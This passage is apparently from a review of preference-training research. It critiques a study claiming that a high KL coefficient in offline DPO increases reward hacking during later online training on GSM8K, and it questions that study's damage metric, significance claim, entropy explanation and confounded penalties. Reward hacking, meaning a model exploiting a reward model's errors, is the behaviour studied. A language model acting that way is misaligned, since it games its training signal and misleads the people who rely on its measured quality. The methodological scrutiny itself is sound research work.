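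Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches despite fresh labels, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They also kept a form of support constraint by letting the policy choose only among its own five most likely tokens at each position when collecting responses for labeling. This constraint is strict at any moment, but the set of permitted outputs changes as the policy learns from new labels. The reference for their KL penalty also changes, because it is a running average of recent policies instead of the original model.

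Developers can combine caution with exploration if they adjust the limits on the policy as they collect new preference labels. They can also select uncertain responses for labeling while penalizing them in the policy they release. Adjusting the limits without new labels is riskier, because the policy can drift toward kinds of responses on which the reward model has never been checked.

### Does a cautious start make later training worse?

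Sahoo and colleagues make the stronger claim that caution in offline training increases reward hacking in later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three KL coefficients (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each version further on GSM8K math problems, with the average score of three reward models as the reward, and measured true quality by the share of correct answers. They added no new preference labels at this stage.

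The paper measures damage by dividing the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adding up the positive differences over the run. Damage rose with the KL coefficient, measuring 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 at the three settings. If the coefficient had no effect, three results would still fall in increasing order one time in six, so three settings are too few to establish significance at the 5% level, although the paper calls the ordering statistically significant. The paper also derives an optimal coefficient by fitting a curve with three free parameters to the three results, but such a curve can pass exactly through almost any three rising points.

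The proposed explanation is that a high KL coefficient makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves the policy more vulnerable to the reward models' errors. However, the three policies began online training with almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy gained a little entropy during that training. According to the paper's own derivation, entropy rises with the KL coefficient, which is the opposite of the proposition the derivation is meant to prove.

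The three runs also differed in the online stage. Its penalty for moving away from the DPO policy was proportional to the same KL coefficient, so the penalty was 7.7 times as strong in the most cautious run as in the least cautious one, before an adjustment for the policy's current distance. Any difference in damage between the runs could therefore come from either stage.

The damage measure is unreliable when the starting accuracy is close to zero. In the least cautious run, the difference between the two ratios fell to about −3 million. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting accuracy to avoid division by zero, so if the recorded starting accuracy was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a difference of this size. A large negative difference means that accuracy improved far more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, and the measure counts this as zero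 damage. The least cautious policy may therefore have the lowest damage figure mainly because of how its accuracy was normalized.

A policy that rarely varies its answers could plausibly learn less from online training, but the question remains open. Testing this would require using the same online penalty in every run, trying more KL coefficients, running several random seeds, and reporting accuracy without normalization.
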